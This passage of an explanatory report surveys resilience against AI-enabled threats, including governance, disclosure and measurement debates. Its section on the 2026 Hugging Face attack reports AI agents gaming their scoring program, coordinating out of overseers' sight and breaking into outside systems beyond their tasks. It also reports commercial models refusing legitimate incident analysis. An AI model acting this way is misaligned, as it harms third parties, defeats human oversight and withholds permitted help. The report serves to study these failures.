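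The assumption allows for small disadvantages. If trustworthy AI is harder to make, so that people's resources grow by 80 per cent a year while the hostile AI's resources double, a hostile AI that starts with 1 per cent of the world's resources needs about 44 years to catch up. If it starts with half, it is ahead within the first year.

Copying fails altogether in some situations. People can't copy a strategy if the AI systems they would use secretly work for the other side, as Demski objects. They also can't copy a strategy they don't understand, which is why the size of the lead matters. And some strategies destroy influence instead of gaining it. People need air, food and uninfected bodies, while an AI may need only electricity and machines, so people gain nothing by answering one disease with another. Christiano presented strategy-stealing as an assumption to examine and discussed many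 ways it could fail. Buterin's filters and sensors are meant to fix one of these by making people less fragile.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far of many AI agents coordinating against an outside organisation. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had deliberately turned off some safeguards. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes what two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher found during six days at OpenAI.

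About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for a way to trick the program that scored them. They attacked mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

No person or program had told the agents to cooperate, so their coordination was emergent at first, but it soon acquired some structure. One agent sent out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and others passed work further down. The agents developed signals for claiming a task, vetoing a plan and telling others to stop, although they sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest, a kind of contribution that free riding usually prevents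 among people. Once the attack was under way, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined, although agents recognised that it went beyond their tasks and at least one refused.

The defenders were slower to put their information together:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | A team at OpenAI noticed both |
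| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Had taken control of a shared software service | OpenAI shut the service down and told its maker the next day |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | OpenAI had resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access |
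| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, which it had reported to the police |
| 19–21 July | | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, told Hugging Face and then the public |

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own systems without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI that sorted its security alerts. The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. This supports Buterin's argument that defenders need access to capable AI that the leading companies don't control, although few organisations have Hugging Face's staff and equipment.

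The attackers' discoveries reached hundreds of agents within hours, but OpenAI did not message Hugging Face until nine days after the break-in began. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the two companies' first accounts of how the agents got in differed in important ways. After that, separate organisations shared a good deal without central direction. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions, contributed to its review and warned the owners of four accounts on other services that the agents had used (OpenAI, 2026). It also reported the flaws to JFrog, the maker of the software service. Willison (2026) counted eight flaws credited to OpenAI in JFrog's release notes.

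This voluntary cooperation came after the damage. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the message board's significance when they allowed the tests to resume. The near misses of May, June and early July gave OpenAI several chances to learn before anyone outside the company suffered serious harm, but the people who noticed them did not pass on what mattered to those who could act.

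METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst, ideally with outside researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's own investigation depended heavily on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI set the period under investigation, agreed on a list of seven questions with METR, and could remove any non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the forum version of the report, readers objected to these limits, and one called for a law requiring companies to submit to an investigation after a serious incident. METR's researchers also had so much to read that they relied on AI, mostly one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case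 the AI failed to state clearly that an agent's behaviour was deceptive.

The attack is some evidence for Finnveden's fear that AI systems will cooperate against people. But these agents ran on two models from one company, and many had the same goal, so the attack is much weaker evidence that superintelligences from different companies, with different goals, would trust one another enough to share the world. It is also weak evidence that separate defenders could survive a hostile superintelligence. The agents were trying to get a better score, made little effort to hide from people, and stopped pursuing the attack when it did not help them. An attacker trying to do lasting harm would have behaved differently, and Hugging Face could not have recovered from every possible attack by replacing its passwords and rebuilding its computers.

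### Where the two sides disagree

Buterin and Kokotajlo both think more time would help, and neither wants a single company or country to build one all-powerful AI and hope it is benevolent. They differ mainly about who will have capable AI when the danger comes. If several groups have systems of similar strength and at least one is trustworthy, the trustworthy one can prepare for attacks by the others. If one hostile system is far ahead, or all the strong systems are hostile, the number of separate defenders hardly matters.

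Buterin and Demski also differ on how the final attack would happen. Buterin's measures work best if an attacker must build a great deal in the open, or if a partial failure would seriously harm the attacker. Demski expects a superintelligence to find a better method than any that people can think of, so he would learn little from seeing that one method would fail. This disagreement is hard to settle with evidence because nobody can test a defence against an unimagined plan in the way they can test a filter against a known disease. General precautions, such as local food stores or controls that work without a network, help somewhat because they don't depend on guessing the method.

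Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about whether to protect everyone or hunt for attackers. Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over any central system built for the hunt. Kokotajlo prefers armour where it works, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody can wear body armour all the time. He thinks armour won't be enough against superintelligence either, so the most powerful AI systems must be trustworthy even if weaker ones are not.

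Kokotajlo therefore wants countries to govern the development of the most advanced AI jointly, through an arrangement roughly like the UN Security Council, with no single country in control. A reader replied that any of the council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, and that two of them, the United States and China, are the main rivals in the AI race.

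## How much coordination resilience needs, and who should supply it

Kokotajlo's plan for countries to govern the most advanced AI jointly would require rival powers to trust one another. Protection against fraud, epidemics and software flaws needs much less, but it usually needs some shared rule or service that no single party would pay for. The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom developed the best-known account of how independent parties can supply such rules and services without one authority over them all.

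### How polycentric governance works

In their 1961 article on American city regions, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren argued that no single size of government suits every public service. A town can light its own streets, but smog drifts across town boundaries, so controlling it takes a larger body. A town can also provide a service without producing it, as Lakewood, California, did by buying its policing from Los Angeles County. The three thought that many governments could work as a system if they competed, made contracts with one another and could turn to a court or other central body when they disagreed.

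Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, studied such arrangements in the field. Her doctoral research, which she retold in *Governing the Commons* (1990), was on the West Basin, a store of groundwater under the coast near Los Angeles. By the early 1950s about 500 users were pumping roughly 90,000 acre-feet (110 million cubic metres) a year, three times what the basin could safely supply, and seawater was seeping in. A user who cut back alone would have saved water mainly for the others to pump.

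Several users had sued the rest in 1945 to make a court divide up the water. The case lasted 16 years, but in 1955 most users agreed to cut their pumping temporarily. The agreement took effect only after users with about 80 per cent of the water rights had signed, so nobody had to cut back alone. The final judgment limited pumping to about 64,000 acre-feet. A state agency, acting as "watermaster", checked how much each user pumped and published the figures every year. Ostrom found that users largely kept to their shares. Because the limit was still twice the safe amount, a new public district taxed pumping to buy imported water, and the county injected fresh water along the coast to keep seawater out.

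No single body ran the basin, but private agreement alone would probably not have saved it. The users needed a court to bind those who refused to sign, and public bodies to measure and tax. From this and many other cases, Ostrom drew eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to meet:

| Condition | In the West Basin | For AI-enabled threats |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who takes part | The court listed every user | Met for one country's banks; broken for AI models that anyone can download |
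| Rules that fit local conditions | Shares reflected past pumping | Often met, since banks and hospitals can choose their own methods |
| Those affected help to make the rules | Users negotiated the cuts | Large companies do; clinics and scam victims seldom do |
| Monitoring | The watermaster published each user's total | Broken where attacks or findings stay secret |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | The court could enforce each share | Possible within a country, rare between countries |
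| Quick, cheap ways to settle conflicts | Slow at first, then routine | Courts take far longer than an attack |
| Freedom to organise | The state let users form their own bodies | Mostly met, though competition law can deter sharing |
| Smaller bodies nested in larger ones | Users, district, county and state | Fairly well developed in cybersecurity, weak for advanced AI |

The users of the West Basin all knew who the others were, and seawater entered the basin slowly enough to leave time for a 16-year lawsuit. They were also harmed by the damage they caused, whereas a criminal or a hostile AI has no stake in the arrangement it attacks. Ostrom's work is therefore better evidence about how defenders can organise themselves than about how they can restrain attackers. British banks meet most of her conditions, but the world's AI model developers meet few of them, mainly because nobody can say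 exactly who belongs to the group.

### Restrict the capability or prepare for it

Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI capabilities within a known group. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor opposed it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and again in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call it "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train capable models, it fails everywhere at once, and the damage is greater if society has not prepared. They prefer defences spread across society, such as AI-assisted security testing for schools and hospitals, rewards for finding flaws in public systems, and controls on the materials for biological weapons.

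Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI is changing the economy slowly but expects danger to arrive much faster. By their account, Thompson points to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because its abilities can surprise even its developers. He reasons that society can't build a defence in advance if nobody knows which dangerous skill the next model will have. He concludes that a government may have to take "extraordinary" measures and stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, because an attacker can use a new model at once, without the years of reorganisation that slow adoption by ordinary firms.

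They consider a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal legislative process. Nuclear nonproliferation had enormous costs, but it was partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equally good bottleneck, so a government serious about containment would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control where researchers may work. It would then face demands to do the same for the next technology. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

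But they don't oppose every restriction. They think that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time, though probably only a few months. A rule that gives defenders three months' early access to every new model keeps them three months ahead for as long as it holds. That is long enough for a browser maker to repair hundreds of flaws, but not long enough to put air filters in millions of buildings. The case for long restrictions is therefore strongest in biology, where preparation is slow and a single failure can do great harm, but those restrictions would also have to stay in place the longest.

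Kapoor and Narayanan admit that spreading defences across society requires a government that can pass laws, fund the work, coordinate its agencies and send out warnings quickly, and that the American government is not known for doing these things well. They think this difficulty partly explains why restrictions appeal to politicians, since a president can impose some of them alone. They also count it as an advantage that resilience puts no costs on AI companies. But without public money, hospitals that had no part in creating the danger will often have to pay.

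In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divided resilience measures into four groups and hoped that people with very different views of AI could support three of them. They conceded that the fourth group would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It includes open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, and several competing regulators instead of one. Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about much the same measures. A government unsure which view is right could start with measures that help in both cases, such as better security in hospitals, before deciding how widely to spread the most capable models.

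### Four attempts at coordination

Companies and governments made several attempts in 2026 to organise a common response. They differ in whom they bind and who pays:

| Initiative | Whom it binds | Who pays | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter on cyber defence, August | Nobody | The signatories named no sums | More than 150 supporters and a list of requests |
| Estonia's cyber doctrine | Nobody, unless the state makes it law | Regulated organisations would pay to meet its standards | A plan, parts of which Estonia had already carried out |
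| OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme | Only those who accept its grants | The Foundation | Over $130 million in grants that it described as nearly final |
| Paris Call, November | Its signatories, by promise alone | It has no budget | Common commitments without deadlines |

Competitors as well as partners signed the open letter. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others had signed it. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* later counted more than 150 signatories, including Google and major banks. The text, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, has separate requests for organisations in general, security companies, governments and AI developers. For example, it asks governments to fund essential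 services that lack staff or money, and AI developers to provide "significant funding", training and access to models.

The letter's phrase "significant funding" is too vague for a clinic to budget on. The letter also doesn't set out how much each signatory should pay or by when, so it doesn't solve the free-rider problem, in which every signatory gains if the others pay. Its most useful proposal may be that security companies judge progress by how many organisations they protect, how fast they contain attacks and whether repairs work. The signatories could publish those figures without waiting for a government.

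Estonia's plan is more specific about what matters most. In 2007 a wave of cyberattacks hit the country's government, banks and media. Ten specialists from ministries, banks, a university and the software company Nortal wrote the new doctrine, *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026). Under it, the state would choose a "Minimum Viable State", the few functions whose loss would endanger life, the financial system, public order or government itself, and rehearse a fallback for each. A regulator could suspend an unsafe service or force it into a fallback mode. Defenders would get legal authority in advance to act within hours, and others could review their actions afterwards.

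This is central coordination within Estonia, but only for a small part of what its people and companies do. Raieste and colleagues also want to organise professionals, reservists, students and ordinary citizens into one national defence effort. Estonia already has a volunteer cyber defence unit, and it keeps copies of essential state records in Luxembourg. A country of 1.4 million people whose public services are almost all online can probably organise this more easily than a large federation.

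The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than either of these efforts, but part of its $25 billion pledge will go to health research, and The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* noted that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would spend the money. A more useful figure is the over $130 million in resilience grants that Zaremba reports in *Resilience in the age of AI*, about 0.5 per cent of the pledge. These grants cover biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The total excludes the $40.5 million in The Hill's headline, which charities could use however they chose, and the $1 million that OpenAI, the company, divided among 14 policy projects, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*.

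Private funders can act faster than a legislature. But the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and owns a large part of it, so one of the main funders of protection against AI depends on an AI company's success. Independent groups that test OpenAI's models would be safer with several sources of income, for the same reason that CVE would be.

Governments and AI companies both signed the Paris Call, which President Macron of France hosted on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the next day, adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, including during training, and to support outside testing "where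 appropriate". The signatories also agreed to publish test results in a standard format but set no date.

The signatories promised less on warnings, recognising only the value of sharing information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the agreement sets no shared limits on risk. Google did sign the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, along with Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Companies may prefer to sign several general declarations because none of them has a monitor to check who complies.

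### When to reveal a weakness in encryption

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks on cryptographic methods. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked only against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so researchers could learn from the publication with little benefit to criminals.

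Later findings were more dangerous. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported them to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when, according to their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, had urged organisations to switch at once to newer encryption standards. Eight large technology companies supported the call.

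Sabin and Olson (2026) reported in *Tech giants issue urgent AI encryption warning* that Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said the systems to worry about were RSA and elliptic curve cryptography. Both rely on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. With RSA, for instance, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody is known to have a practical way to recover them from the product if they are large enough. The new standards use different mathematics. American agencies said there was not yet an "immediate and widespread threat".

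The dispute is over whether the research itself should have continued. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause it, partly for fear that China would steal the work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI defend such testing because it gives defenders time to act, and note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also argued in December for careful disclosure without slowing the research.

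A pause makes sense if the main danger is theft, since thieves can't steal a method that hasn't been written down. It makes less sense if others are close to the same discovery. Suppose five other groups each have an independent 20 per cent chance of making it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, whatever the American companies do. Nobody knows the real figures, but two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others could make the discoveries too.

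Secrecy about the details harms defenders unusually little, because the remedy is already public and an organisation can adopt the new standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones. Delay does more harm, because anyone who records encrypted messages today may be able to read them later. An upgrade in 2027 won't protect a medical record that someone copied in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. Every other organisation has to pay for its own upgrade and decide when to make it, so the clinic with its old equipment will probably be late again.

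A few companies and one government also decided when to warn the banks and hospitals everywhere that use the same encryption, without consulting them. The NSA had an obvious reason to want the weakness repaired and a possible reason to delay the repair, since the agency might exploit the weakness itself, as it did with the Windows flaw behind WannaCry. There is no public evidence that it put spying first in this case, and according to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than even the companies expected.

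### What separate parties rarely supply

Most defence work can stay with separate parties, but these cases leave a few shared functions that no party has enough reason to provide alone. Of these, a common vocabulary needs the least authority. CVE gave software flaws common names, and the signatories in Paris want to classify AI incidents in the same way. A private body can often write such rules and let governments adopt them. Zaremba gives the example of electricity, which became safe partly through independent testing laboratories and the National Electrical Code. A private association writes this American code, and states and cities make it binding.

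Early warning is harder because the party that reports a danger often suffers for it, as South Africa did after reporting the Omicron variant. An AI company that reports an incident may lose customers or face a lawsuit. A legislature could require the few companies that build the most capable models to report serious incidents within a fixed time, and protect them from some of the consequences of reporting. Each company would still be free to decide how to prevent incidents.

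When several parties know of a weakness, they have to agree on a disclosure date, because otherwise the most impatient one sets it. The custom of waiting 90 days before disclosure works for ordinary software because each product has a maker who can repair it, but RSA has no single maker. A better arrangement for such cases would include standards bodies and specialists from other countries, and would not let an agency that also breaks codes make the final decision. But more participants would make a leak more likely, so the group would have to stay small.

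Helping the weakest organizations takes money more than authority. If a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million went to cybersecurity, and all of that went to America's roughly 6,000 hospitals, each would get a one-time payment of about $5,400, which would not pay a specialist for a month. Large suppliers can do more by making updates automatic, and a hospital network has a selfish reason to pay for the security of a clinic connected to it. Organizations without such a connection will get help only if governments pay for it.

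A last resort is a body that can order someone to stop, which makes it the function closest to central command and the most open to abuse. Estonia's doctrine would give a regulator this power over important services. The developers who signed the Paris Call promised to be able to shut down their own models, but the agreement gives nobody the power to make them do it. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and the US administration has rejected or withdrawn several. VandeHei approves of the arrangement but compares it to a secret regulatory regime. If this account is accurate, the United States already has a last resort, but neither voters nor other countries can see what standard it applies. Estonia's combination of powers granted in advance and reviewed afterwards would be safer.

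Elinor Ostrom's later research on American police supports this division of labour. She and her colleagues found that small and medium-sized departments generally did better than large ones at patrols and answering calls, while crime laboratories and training benefited from a larger scale. Defence against AI-enabled threats seems similar, since a bank knows its customers and a hospital knows its machines, but neither can maintain a worldwide list of flaws. Only a threat that could harm everyone through a single failure calls for a worldwide body of last resort, and none exists.

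### Measuring resilience

Measuring resilience would make it easier for governments to decide who needs help. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* offers a way to measure it for whole countries, using three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers conditions that expose a society to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers the means of immediate response, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training and the screening of DNA orders. The data can come from statistics, questionnaires or expert judgement.

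A trial with public data on Australia found some specific gaps, including in medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity, but could not establish whether the country was resilient enough, and nobody has defined what "enough" would be. Many of the available figures were international rankings, in which a country can rise without improving if others get worse. Some indicators also measure what matters only very indirectly. For example, one suggestion is to estimate the supply of security specialists from the number of people who use GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

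There is also no settled way to combine the indicators. Gandhi, Cihon and their colleagues gave Australia no overall score. If one country is good at preventing attacks and another at recovering from them, which ranks higher depends on the weight given to each skill. A national average can also hide the weakest organisation. If 99 hospitals score 90 out of 100 and one scores 10, the average is 89.2, which looks excellent even if the weak hospital's network gives access to all the others.

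In 2026, Simons and colleagues reversed the method to assess how much a company adds to or takes from society's resilience. Their analysis covers companies that deploy AI agents, whether or not those companies train the models. A widely used product increases vulnerability, because more people suffer if it fails. The company can increase coping capacity by giving customers tools to notice a failure and respond quickly, and adaptive capacity by publishing what it has learned from failures. Simons and colleagues tried the method on Microsoft's public documents.

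Public documents are a reasonable place to start because outsiders can check them, but they mainly show what a company says it does. A careful company that publishes little may score worse than a careless one that publicises its work well. Neither version of the framework has yet passed the most important test, which is whether countries or companies with better scores suffer less when something goes wrong. Testing this will take years of records on comparable incidents. Until then, rehearsals such as those in Estonia's doctrine can give more direct evidence, because a hospital that disconnects its network for a day learns how long it can treat patients without it.
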